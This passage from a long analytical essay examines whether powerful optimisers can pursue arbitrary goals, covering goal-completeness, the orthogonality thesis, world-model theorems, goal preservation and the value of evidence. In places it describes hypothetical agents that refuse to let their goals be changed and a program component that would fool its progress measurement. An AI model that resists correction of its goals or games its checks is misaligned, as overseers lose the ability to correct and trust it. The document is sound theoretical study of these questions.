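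The commenters are right that the analogy fails here. The exact definition of Turing-completeness doesn't mention speed, because a slow computer gives the same answer as a fast one, but an optimiser can fail by being too slow, as an ambulance does when it arrives too late. Random action won't always succeed eventually either, because some mistakes are permanent. A robot that moves at random will probably break the vase before it puts it on the right shelf. Deciding how well a system must do to count as "effective" requires a way to compare its performance across different goals, and the bits measure and its rivals give conflicting results.

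Shapira made a more modest claim in later comments. He wrote that humans are goal-complete because many humans can produce plans that should do much better than chance on a very broad range of goals. A person could fit this description and still be far better at some goals than at others, so it implies broad retargetability but not value-independence. He also listed natural selection as goal-complete, but it doesn't fit his definition because nobody can give it an arbitrary goal.

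An engineer in the same discussion argued that general-purpose chips took over because they were cheap and reliable, and that careful designers still don't trust them with everything. The engineer had examined a water heater with a thermal fuse that would shut it off even if its chip failed. Shapira accepted that narrow systems would survive where they were cheaper, and mentioned chips built solely to mine Bitcoin, which are far more efficient at that task than any general-purpose processor.

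### One general method or many tools

The Bitcoin chip is a problem for the premise that powerful optimisers use general methods, because it can do only one thing. The premise may still be true of the engineers who designed the chip, since they could have designed many other things.

In a long exchange of blog posts in 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how much of intelligence is general. The posts were later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They mainly debated whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Yudkowsky found this more plausible than Hanson did, partly because he thought a few discoveries about how to think could bring large gains on many problems at once.

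Yudkowsky used "insight" for knowledge that makes a wide range of problems much easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. He also described the layers of work behind a bridge. Natural selection produced human brains, people used those brains to develop science, science led to a theory of gravity, and engineers used the theory to design the bridge. Most of these layers are useful for far more than bridges. In his view, people badly underestimate the brain's own algorithms because they can't observe them. His evidence was the chimpanzee, which by his figure shares 95% of human DNA and has a similar brain. People can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" in order, but they can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France.

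Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968, his team could demonstrate hypertext, email and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became dramatically more productive than anyone else. Hanson concluded that to be effective, most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that the small insights usually come from a large community of people making and using the tools. In a later post, he compared minds to cities. He argued that a city works well when people have got many details right, so no one has a deep theory that would let a planner design a vastly better New York. He expected minds to improve gradually for the same reason.

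According to AI Impacts, a research group, Hanson thinks that intelligence comes from many tools, none of them fully general, and that the more specific ones hold most of the value. He also reads the research on human uniqueness as showing that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear change in its architecture.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to give a computer common sense by entering an enormous number of facts by hand. Hanson thought Lenat might be right that knowledge was the bottleneck for AI. Yudkowsky proposed replacing every English word in a system with a random label and seeing what the system could still do. He argued that Deep Blue would play chess as before, while Cyc would understand almost nothing except some simple mathematics. Hanson replied that random labels would also destroy a person's ability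 to hold a conversation, so the test was a poor measure of the knowledge that makes conversation possible.

The chimpanzee comparison partly supports Yudkowsky. Humans diverged from chimpanzees too recently to have evolved a separate skill for each thing they can now do, so some of the differences between the species must be useful across many subjects. But one such difference could be an ability to learn from other people, and most of what a person learns this way consists of particular skills and facts, such as calculus, which nobody raised alone would invent. Large language models, which came after the debate, give some support to each side. The same training procedure makes a model competent in both chemistry and law, but it requires a vast quantity of text in which people have recorded small insights.

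Leda Cosmides, a psychologist, and John Tooby, an anthropologist, argued in *Origins of Domain Specificity* (1994) that natural selection would not have produced a mind that relied only on general methods. One reason was that a learner has no general standard of success. Good behaviour towards a sibling differs from good behaviour towards a mate, and the number of descendants, which is the result that counts in evolution, is known too late for anyone to learn from it. They also argued that some useful regularities cannot be observed within one lifetime, such as the poorer average health of children whose parents are close relatives, and that a mind with no built-in guidance would have far too many possible actions to consider.

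Cosmides's best-known evidence comes from a puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to check an if-then rule. Typically, fewer than a quarter choose correctly when the rule is about letters and numbers. About three quarters do when the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must give something in return, so that checking it means looking for cheats. She proposed that people have a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats. Critics have offered explanations that don't involve such a mechanism, for example that the story makes the relevant cards more obvious.

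If Cosmides and Tooby are right, people will be better at goals that resemble the problems their ancestors faced, but they can still pursue others. They use their evolved abilities to prove theorems, and even to avoid having children. A mind made of specialised mechanisms could serve many goals, and how well it served each would depend on whether it had suitable mechanisms. In the Bayesian argument for value-independence, general methods are what would let an optimiser pursue any goal, but a large enough collection of narrow methods might do nearly as well.

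Eric Drexler made a proposal of this kind for AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that a large set of AI services, each with a limited task, could together do everything people want from a superintelligent machine, without any one system pursuing its own long-term goals. Flint gives a program that identifies faces in images as an example of an intelligent system that is not an agent in Drexler's sense. Customers could redirect the whole collection by choosing different services, so its power to achieve a new goal would depend on which services already existed and how quickly developers could add others.

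Drexler expected AI services to do much of that development work. A service that can produce a competent system for any task needs very broad abilities itself, so his proposal moves generality to a different part of the economy without removing it. The reviewer of Flint's essay had another doubt, that goal-directed behaviour can arise in systems nobody designed as agents. They thought this would be hard to avoid in very powerful systems.

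### What an agent must know to achieve many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about what broad competence requires. The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, in which each action leads from one state to another with some fixed probability. A goal can be to reach a certain state next or at any time in the future, or it can combine several such goals as steps in a sequence or as alternatives. For example, a robot's goal might be to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

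The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have. Since the comparison is always with the best possible agent for the same goal, an agent can meet this standard even if some goals are nearly impossible. The theorem is that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can estimate every transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

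√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error is at most about 0.075 when the probability is 0.5, the depth is 101 and δ is 0.1. The same bound holds for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, if it can handle goals of depth 901.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a door opens with some fixed probability each time a robot pushes it. The robot may raise its left arm and then try to have the door open at most r times in 100 pushes, or raise its right arm and then try to have it open more than r times. It can't change this probability, so it should choose whichever result is more likely. If the probability is 0.7, the best choice is "more than r" for every r up to 69 and "at most r" from 70 upwards. An observer can work out that the probability is about 0.7 by repeating the offer with different values of r and watching which arm the robot raises.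 A less reliable robot will switch at a slightly different value, which makes the estimate less exact.

The proof needs only n goals of this type. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that can do certain simple tasks must have enough knowledge of its environment, in principle, to plan for any goal, which helps the case for value-independence. But the theorem shows only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour. As the paper acknowledges, it doesn't follow that the agent can use this information to plan. The knowledge may also be poor for rare events. If an event's probability is 0.001, with the same depth and δ as in the first example, the error could be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. The agent could therefore do badly at a goal that depends on such an event.

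The theorem also can't show that power requires generality, because it starts from an agent that is already competent at many goals. *General agents need world models*, the original conference version, states in its lay summary that agents "can't do things unless they learn an accurate model of the task", which is stronger than what it proves. Its second theorem covers agents whose goals all concern what happens immediately after their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It will push a door if pushing works 70% of the time and pulling works 20%, and also if the figures are 90% and 10%. Richens and colleagues show that even if the agent always makes the best choice for such goals, its choices need not reveal anything definite about any single probability.

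The theorem also doesn't cover agents with only one goal, since nobody can offer them a series of different bets. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much one can learn about an environment from an agent that behaves optimally in it for a single reward function over states. The answer is exactly n log₂ m bits, where n is now the number of states and m is the number of actions available in each. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 5²⁰ possible policies, which are complete rules for which action to take in each state. Each policy is best in an equal share of all possible environments, so learning which is best gives about 46 bits. That leaves most of the environment unknown, since describing it fully would take 1,900 probabilities.

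The number of bits is the same for every reward function that doesn't value all states equally. In this limited respect, all goals require equal knowledge, although the facts an agent needs depend on its goal. The equality also relies on having no prior reason to expect one action to work better than another. Someone who already knows that doors usually open when pushed will learn less from watching a robot push one.

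*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions, that the agent never acts at random and that it can see the whole state of its environment. It also shows that bets between two possible sequences of events are enough. Oddly, the theorem holds even for an agent that can't see anything. Once such an agent has chosen its bet, no strategy beats moving at random, because it has unlimited time and will keep returning to the door. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. Shapira's random searcher also has unlimited time, and both cases need every state to be reachable from every other, which rules out permanent mistakes such as breaking a vase.

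Real agents are unlikely to meet the theorem's standard for every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, studied agents that never act at random and that choose each action from only the current state and the goal. They proved that, for any given standard, such an agent will fall below it on some sufficiently deep goal unless the agent is optimal. For example, if an agent has one weak step, where its action works only 99% as often as the best one, a goal that requires 69 successes in a row at that step cuts its chance of success to half that of an optimal agent. A goal that requires 459 cuts it to about 1% of the optimal agent's chance.

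This counts against strict value-independence for any imperfect agent of that kind, but it is a result about worst cases. In an experiment by Richens and colleagues, an agent learned to act in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tested, the agent failed completely at some goals. They could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, because the agent did well on average.

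Lu and colleagues conclude that general agents are specialists in particular sets of goals, and they propose testing an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. The tester must already know each transition's true probability, so the test can confirm an agent's knowledge but can't reveal anything new about the environment. They have in mind agents built on large language models, which are far easier to redirect than a chess engine because they accept goals in ordinary language. The paper cites studies in which these agents still perform much better in some environments than in others. Lu and colleagues point out that success on a website often depends on a single step, such as logging in or choosing the right version of a product.

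## The arguments that intelligence and final goals vary independently

The orthogonality thesis is about all agents that could exist, and a limit on one kind of agent may not apply to others. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, so that each point stands for a possible agent. He claims that agents could occupy nearly all of this graph. For example, an extremely intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating more digits of pi.

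Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the independence of intelligence and final goals. A very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal must also be connected to the machinery that makes an agent's decisions to count as the agent's goal, and this may take some processing power. An agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a logically possible combination is not necessarily easy to build, even for people who already know how to build the intelligent part.

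Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental rationality, roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on this, because the man could still be intelligent in Bostrom's sense. For example, he could be excellent at predicting which dental treatments will hurt and booking them all for Tuesdays.

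This definition answers the objection that wanting only paperclips is itself a sign of low intelligence. Arbital adds that if a machine can build a shell of solar collectors around a star, refusing to call it intelligent won't make it any less powerful. But a definition can't show that intelligence and final goals vary independently, because things with separate definitions can still be correlated, as height and weight are.

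### Belief, desire and alien minds

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that belief alone cannot motivate action. Two people who both believe it is about to rain may act differently because one wants to stay dry and the other wants to enjoy the rain. If Hume was right, even a very intelligent agent that discovered certain things were worth pursuing would not pursue them because of that discovery alone, and no amount of learning would make a paperclip maximiser care about something else unless what it learned was relevant to a desire it already had.

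Philosophers still dispute Hume's view, but Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Even if anyone who understands that cruelty is wrong feels some reluctance to be cruel, an agent with a strong enough standing desire for paperclips could feel this reluctance and still be cruel to make them, as a smoker may worry about cancer and still light a cigarette. Such an agent is therefore possible, but it may work less well than one that doesn't have to keep overriding its own reluctance.

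An agent might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. To plan around people, it would need to know what they believe about cruelty, but it could know this without agreeing, as a historian can explain a medieval theology without accepting it. Finally, Bostrom suggests that a mind might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to belief or desire. He says this would help only if someone could build such a mind to pursue any given goal. Since that is the claim in dispute, the suggestion answers an objection but adds no support for the claim.

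*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values, which evolved organisms don't have. Bostrom could accept this about organisms, because he thinks human minds form a small cluster among possible minds and warns against expecting machines to share human drives. But if we can't infer from evolved minds which goals come with intelligence in other minds, we also can't infer from them that intelligence comes with no particular goals.

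The Arbital entry argues from the number of possible minds. A million bits can describe 2^1,000,000 different minds, so a claim that no mind has some property has that many chances to be false. The entry acknowledges that one could argue in the same way that some powerful mind believes that 2 + 2 = 5. A commenter compared this to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. The commenter also gave the example of an agent with circular preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It would pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, with less money.

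Yudkowsky replied that the number of possible minds was only meant to loosen the assumption that all AIs must want the same thing, and that his later arguments don't apply equally to circular preferences. They don't apply equally to bad arithmetic either. An engineer who believes that 2 + 2 = 5 will build bridges that fall down, but there is no obvious reason why an engineer who wants paperclips would.

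### Armstrong's three steps

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. He defends a narrower version that covers only goals that are simple enough to use and don't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues that highly intelligent agents with almost any such goal could exist, and that people who could build human-level or superhuman AI could give it almost any such goal. He sets aside the dispute over objective moral truths because no evidence can currently settle it.

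To show that the agents could exist, Armstrong pairs each measurable goal with a reward signal. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, would pursue whatever reward it received. AIXI can't exist in the physical world, so he imagines a similar agent designing a machine that can. If the designer succeeds, its machine is an intelligent agent with the required goal. But a critic would question whether it can succeed, because no designer, however intelligent, could produce an efficient paperclip maximiser if the laws of physics don't allow one.

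Armstrong's better argument lists what a critic would have to accept. If no efficient agent could have some goal, then a society that badly wanted to build one could not do so in a million years, even with enormous resources, and no training or evolution could ever produce one. The society could not pursue the goal effectively itself either, since a society can count as an agent. Armstrong thinks this contradicts everything we know about human nature. He is surely right about a goal such as making paperclips, but the society might be making them for money or out of fear. The argument therefore assumes that what people can achieve when they pursue a goal for such reasons shows what an agent with that final goal could do.

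The next step assumes that human-level AI is possible. If an AI's design has a separate utility function, its builders can substitute another. For other designs, Armstrong begins with the range of human motives, from those of religious saints to those of serial killers. He argues that builders could give an AI any goal that even one person has had, for example by copying that person's brain. They could then extend the range, perhaps by taking the copied mind of a charity worker obsessed with saving lives and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising paperclips", or by building an agent whose only aim is to frustrate someone else's plans. He admits that replacing the goal in a copied mind is speculative.

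Armstrong also points out that a person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task, and that the gun doesn't change their intelligence. One could therefore combine the gunman and the victim in one program. The gunman part only has to measure progress towards a goal and punish the rest of the program for failure. But the victim part's own goal is still only to survive, and if it found a way to fool the measurement, it would stop working on the task. So the program behaves as if it had the gunman's goal only while achieving it is easier than cheating. Armstrong suggests that a human-like victim would soon adopt the goal as its own, as some hostages come to sympathise with their captors, but other kinds of mind might not.

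For superhuman AI, Armstrong considers two ways the thesis could fail. The first, which he calls convergence, is that every superintelligence people could build would end up with one of a few goals. He replies that for this to be true, builders who knew about the pull towards these goals and used every available method to resist it would still have to fail every time. He also asks why their failures would produce only a few goals rather than a wider range. The second, incompleteness, is that there are large categories of goals a superintelligence could not have. Armstrong says his argument works less well here, a significant concession because incompleteness alone would make the thesis false.

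Armstrong's next argument involves an Oracle, a superhuman AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A human-level AI with any goal could be connected to it, ask what each of its options would lead to, and choose the best. Together they would be a superintelligence with that goal. This works if there are few options. But if a plan has 30 steps and 10 choices at each step, there are 10³⁰ plans, and asking about all of them at a billion questions a second would take about 30 trillion years. The human-level AI would have to decide which plans to ask about, and it has only human-level skill at this. It could instead ask the Oracle for the best plan, but then the Oracle would already be a planner that accepts any goal, which is what Armstrong set out to show was possible.

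Armstrong suggests other tricks. In one, people get a morally motivated AI to work on a task for a day by promising it a later reward, switch it off at the end of the day so that nobody has to provide the reward, and start again with a fresh copy. He accepts that any of these tricks might fail, and doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for agents that people could build. But he argues that a critic of the thesis must believe that every such trick would fail.

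### Making paperclips for money

Yudkowsky's main argument in the Arbital entry is simpler:

1. If aliens credibly offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we could work out how to make a great many.
2. We would do this by answering two factual questions: how many paperclips would a given plan produce, and which plan would produce a lot?
3. These questions are no harder for someone who wants paperclips than for someone who wants money.
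4. Therefore an agent could do the same reasoning with paperclips as its final goal.

The first premise is hard to deny when the goal is making paperclips, but it fails for some other goals. For example, no payment would enable us to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Yudkowsky accepts that the goal itself limits how well any agent can achieve it.

The third premise requires less than Hume's theory of motivation does. It requires only that one can answer factual questions without deciding what is worth wanting. Arbital notes that this doesn't quite show that the agent would reason well, because an efficient agent must choose which experiments to run and which questions to spend computing time on, which requires some kind of ranking. It replies that an agent can value knowledge as a means. If we can see that studying electromagnetism would eventually lead to more paperclips,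 an equally intelligent paperclip maximiser can see it too, without being curious about electromagnetism.

Critics have objected to the step from working for money to wanting paperclips for their own sake, arguing that an agent will be better at getting something if it wants it as an end. On this view, a machine that values resources as an end would beat one that acquires them only to make paperclips. Yudkowsky, in *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, replies that doing one thing for the sake of another, without spoiling one's later plans, is a routine part of thinking. The "almost" in his title is needed because working out that resources are useful takes time, which an agent with a built-in desire for them would save. The delay may be small, since an agent can reach this conclusion once and remember it.

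A less obvious difference is that the aliens decide what counts as a paperclip. A paid worker who is unsure can ask them, or wait to see whether they pay, but a paperclip maximiser has nobody to ask. One commenter on the Arbital entry wondered whether it might loosen its definition after learning that static electricity can hold papers together. The maximiser needs a definition that stays usable as it learns more, and the story about the aliens doesn't show that it could have one.

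Payment also keeps people working on things they find pointless. An agent that made paperclips for their own sake might reflect on its goal and drop it, or keep it only because of a blind spot that also made it worse at planning. Paid workers would then outperform it. Yudkowsky says such a handicap would count against the thesis, so he needs a separate argument that the agent could reflect on its goal and keep it.

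### Weak and strong orthogonality

Weak orthogonality implies only that some possible agent pursues paperclips. Strong orthogonality adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unusually complicated, and that its only difficulty is finding plans that produce paperclips. Arbital also describes strong orthogonality as the claim that an agent with a given final goal could achieve it at least as well as a superintelligent version of us could if we were paid to.

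Jessica Taylor, in *the obliqueness thesis*, translates the strong form into a claim about the length of programs:

length of agent ≈ length of intelligence + length of goal + a constant

Suppose a general planner takes 10 million bits of code and a definition of paperclips takes 20,000. If the strong form is true, the whole agent should take about 10,020,000 bits, plus a constant for joining the parts. A shoe maximiser should take the same number if the definition of shoes is equally long. The strong form would be false if the paperclip maximiser also needed 3 million bits of machinery to keep it pursuing paperclips. It would also be false if the planner already contained most of the definition of shoes, because a shoe maximiser would then be unusually short. Taylor thinks goals and mental machinery do overlap like this, and rejects the strong form.

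A short program can still be slow, so this version doesn't account for goals that might slow an agent down. Paul Christiano's doubts, in the comments on Arbital, are mostly about efficiency. He imagines a powerful agent with many internal processes, some of which tend to multiply regardless of the agent's goal. An agent with an outside goal, such as making paperclips, might have to keep using resources to suppress them, leaving fewer for everything else, while an agent that only wanted to spread its own influence could let them run.

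How much this would matter depends on the size of the loss. Christiano considers two projects racing to develop powerful AI, where luck typically changes each project's productivity by a factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap would still be more productive about 48% of the time. He would regret a 5% loss but not consider it catastrophic. He also warns that a sloppy argument can make one approach to AI seem 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective.

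Mathematicians have described idealised agents that work with any utility function, including some that can reason about changing themselves. Arbital reports that, as of early 2017, the most advanced of these needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If a statement of size n takes 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, one of size 5 takes about 4 billion steps and one of size 10 takes more than 10³⁰⁸. Yudkowsky sees no sign that efficient versions would be possible only for some goals. Christiano replies that agents with unlimited computing power provide no evidence about efficiency. His reply is a good one against the strong form but is much weaker against the weak form.

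### Would the agent keep its goal?

An agent that can rewrite itself might lose its original goal as it becomes more intelligent. Bostrom argues that it would have a reason to preserve its present goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Arbital gives the example of offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it because he judges the consequences by his current values. Similarly, suppose a paperclip maximiser expects to make a million paperclips if it keeps its goal, but only ten if it switches to thumbtacks. It won't switch, because it has no reason to value the extra thumbtacks.

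*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. If orthogonality holds, most goals are possible end points. At the other extreme, every path might lead to a single goal. The number of end points could also fall in between, which would give builders some choice of goal, but less than under orthogonality.

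Gandhi's refusal shows that an agent would try to keep its goal. As a commenter on Arbital pointed out, it doesn't show that the agent could do so while becoming arbitrarily powerful. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, also deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has. If Gandhi takes the pill, he no longer has his old goal, so neglecting it afterwards isn't irrational in this way.

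This seems right about what Gandhi does after taking the pill. But when he decides whether to take it, he still wants nobody to be murdered, and taking it is a poor way to achieve that. Even if Southan and colleagues are right about what rationality requires, an agent built to choose whichever action it expects to produce the most paperclips would refuse to change its goal in the thumbtack case.

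### Goals that intelligence would disturb

Armstrong excludes goals that are too complicated to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. This exception rules out nearly all goals. A complete list of which settings are acceptable on a panel of eight switches takes only 256 bits, but an arbitrary list for 300 switches takes 2³⁰⁰ bits, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The goals people discuss are unusual because they have short descriptions, so in practice "more or less any goal" has to mean any goal that someone could state.

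The agent that wants to be less intelligent is a different sort of exception. Armstrong allows that it could start out with any level of intelligence, but says that it wouldn't stay at that level long and that it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent. Even an agent without such a goal may have good reason to give up intelligence, if thinking uses a lot of resources and its goal no longer requires much thought. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

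Other goals refer to the agent in a way that makes them change as it improves. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of mathematical rules powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable, and showed how to construct one. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. If the agent improves, its goal then refers to a still more intelligent version, which has a different Gödel statement.

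The goal is an exception because one can't vary this agent's intelligence while leaving its goal unchanged. Being unachievable isn't enough to make it an exception, since Armstrong says elsewhere that an agent can have a logically impossible goal, such as disproving a basic rule of logic. *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) lists self-referential contradictions as one of four possible weaknesses of the theory. These contradictions refute the claim that every combination of intelligence and goal is possible, but they don't affect goals without such self-reference, like making paperclips or shoes.

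### When others reward a change of goal

Bostrom's argument for goal preservation has exceptions that don't depend on strange goals. An agent might simplify its utility function to save memory, for example, or change its goal because others would then treat it better. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, develop the second possibility. They imagine a villain with a brain scanner who will destroy everything an agent values unless it changes its utility function. Because the scanner would detect pretence, the agent serves its present goal best by actually giving it up.

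Bargaining can also give an optimiser a reason to change its goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser promises Alice a reward for her help. Once she has helped, giving her the reward would only use up resources for making paperclips, so she expects it to break its promise and refuses to help. She would agree if the maximiser could visibly rewrite its utility function to give broken promises a large penalty. If her help adds 100 paperclips and the reward uses resources that would have made 20, the maximiser gains 80 paperclips by changing its goal. It makes the change because it judges its options by its old goal, as Gandhi does when he refuses the pill.

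Others must be able to see at least part of such an agent's utility function, and the agent must care how they treat it. Miller and colleagues argue that the changes it makes will depend on how well it understands bargaining, and therefore on its intelligence. They also describe how a series of sensible changes could lead to disaster. A paperclip maximiser forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximiser, and both change their utility functions to value the two products equally. They then meet a more hostile agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. If peace would bring enough extra thumbtacks, their shared utility function favours accepting, and the former paperclip maximiser comes to hate paperclips. It could have avoided this by insisting in the first agreement that it would never accept a change that was bad for its original goal.

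Miller and colleagues present such cases as counterexamples to strong orthogonality, but they define the term differently from Yudkowsky. They take it to mean that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in every environment. Weak orthogonality requires only that each combination is possible in some environment. Their examples therefore don't contradict weak orthogonality in either their sense or Yudkowsky's. For instance, an agent far more powerful than everyone around it would not need to change its goal to please them.

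Their scanner also creates a problem for Yudkowsky's comparison with paid workers. If a villain scanned agents and attacked any that had paperclips as a final goal, someone who makes paperclips for money would pass the scan and carry on working, while a paperclip maximiser would have to change its goal or fight. The paid worker could therefore make more paperclips than an equally intelligent maximiser. This contradicts the version of strong orthogonality that compares how well the two would do. It does not contradict the version that compares how difficult their reasoning is, because working out how to make paperclips is equally hard for both.

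### How much these arguments establish

The claim that a powerful optimiser could pursue any goal has four readings, but the arguments give good support only to weak orthogonality. For goals that can be stated and don't depend on the agent's own intelligence, nobody has identified an obstacle that would affect every possible design. Armstrong's list of consequences makes such an obstacle implausible, at least for goals like making paperclips.

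The arguments give some support to the claim that one machine could accept many different goals. Examples of such a machine are a planner with a replaceable utility function and an Oracle that could be connected to one human-level AI after another. But the arguments show this only for machines designed that way. A copy of a religious saint's brain may be just as intelligent but very hard to redirect to other goals.

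Even strong orthogonality does not imply value-independence, because it compares separate agents, each of which may have a design suited only to its own goal.

The arguments also give no reason to expect real design or training to produce all goals equally often. Armstrong says the first builders of AI will probably aim at a narrow range of goals. Bostrom thinks it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi than one that values human welfare.

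## What Bayesian inference contributes to every goal

People use "Bayesian" for two different claims about intelligence. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky uses it for a claim about how to measure results, writing that the improbability of getting an equally good outcome by chance is the foundation of "my Bayesian view of intelligence". The 2012 commenter who traced value-independence to Bayes' theorem was describing a claim about method, that intelligence works by applying the theorem to evidence.

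The bits measure is connected to Bayes' theorem, because an outcome that chance rarely produces can be evidence that something was optimising for it. If chance sets a panel of eight switches, they all come up on once in 256 tries. A perfect machine with that goal turns them all on every time, so seeing them all on multiplies the odds in favour of such a machine by 256. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post warned that a high score isn't always evidence of optimisation. If every optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome worth only 10 bits is evidence that none was at work, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries.

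But the measure applies to any result, however it was produced. Evolution can score many bits without weighing any hypotheses, and so can a machine that tries every setting in turn. Only the claim about method could support value-independence, because it is about something inside the optimiser that might stay the same when the goal changes.

An agent that has seen some evidence E rates an action A by its expected utility:

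EU(A | E) = Σ_H P(H | E) × U(A, H)

The sum is over the hypotheses H. The goal enters only through U, which Bayes' theorem doesn't use, so two agents with the same priors and likelihoods will draw the same conclusions from the same evidence even if one wants paperclips and the other wants shoes.

This division also applies to agents that nobody designed in two parts. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. If an agent's preferences among a rich enough set of acts meet a few coherence conditions, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, together with a utility function whose unit and zero point are arbitrary.

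### Why free evidence never lowers expected utility

Drawing the same conclusions doesn't guarantee that both agents will benefit from them. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility, whatever its utility function, if getting the evidence uses up nothing the agent values. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Ayer imagined a bet on a horse called Eclipse. The bettor could calculate its chance of winning from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. If a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, as certain philosophers held, both figures are correct. Good answered that an agent can expect to do at least as well, and sometimes better, by acting on the figure based on more evidence.

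Suppose a warehouse holds either steel or leather, with equal probability. A paperclip maker can run its production line, which is worth 10 if the warehouse holds steel and 0 if it holds leather, or it can take a safe option worth 6. Running the line has an expected utility of 5, so the paperclip maker takes the safe option. Now suppose it can first use a free test that is right 80% of the time. Half the time the test indicates steel. Steel is then 80% likely and running the line is worth 8, so the paperclip maker runs it. The other half of the time the test indicates leather, running the line is worth only 2, and the paperclip maker takes the safe option. With the test it gets 7 on average, which is 1 more than the 6 it would get without it.

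A shoe maker has the same payoffs, except that its line needs leather. It draws the same conclusion from each test result but does the opposite, running its line when the test indicates leather, and its expected payoff also rises from 6 to 7. Another agent wants only to stay idle, which is worth 10 to it whatever the warehouse holds. It can learn as much from the test as the others, but it stays idle either way, so the test neither raises nor lowers its payoff.

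Good's proof generalises this. An agent that chooses at once gets the expected utility of its best single act:

max_A Σ_H P(H) U(A, H)

An agent that first observes which result E occurs can choose a different act for each result:

Σ_E P(E) max_A Σ_H P(H | E) U(A, H)

The prior P(H) is the average of the posteriors P(H | E), weighted by the probability of each result. The expected utility of choosing at once is therefore equal to:

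max_A Σ_E P(E) Σ_H P(H | E) U(A, H)

The last two expressions differ only in where the maximum is taken. An agent that looks at the result before choosing can pick the best act for each result, instead of one act for all of them. It could still pick the same act every time, so looking can't lower its expected utility. Looking raises it unless a single act is best whatever the result, as staying idle is for the idle agent. This holds for any utility function U, so it is the strongest formal support for the idea that inference serves every goal.

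The theorem concerns expectations, so evidence can still lead to a worse result in a particular case. One time in ten, the test will indicate steel when the warehouse holds leather, and the paperclip maker will get 0 instead of the 6 it would have taken without the test.

Others had found similar results before Good. Torsell recounts that Frank Ramsey had proved one in an unpublished note and that Savage had included one in his book. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a related argument in 1931. She compared two gamblers facing the same series of bets and showed that the one with more information about the events could expect to gain at least as much as the other.

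### Choosing between tests

An agent with time for only one of two tests needs to know which is better. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses a definition from three earlier writers, in which one experiment is more informative than another if it is at least as good for every possible decision. An experiment here is any procedure whose results have known probabilities under each hypothesis, such as the warehouse test.

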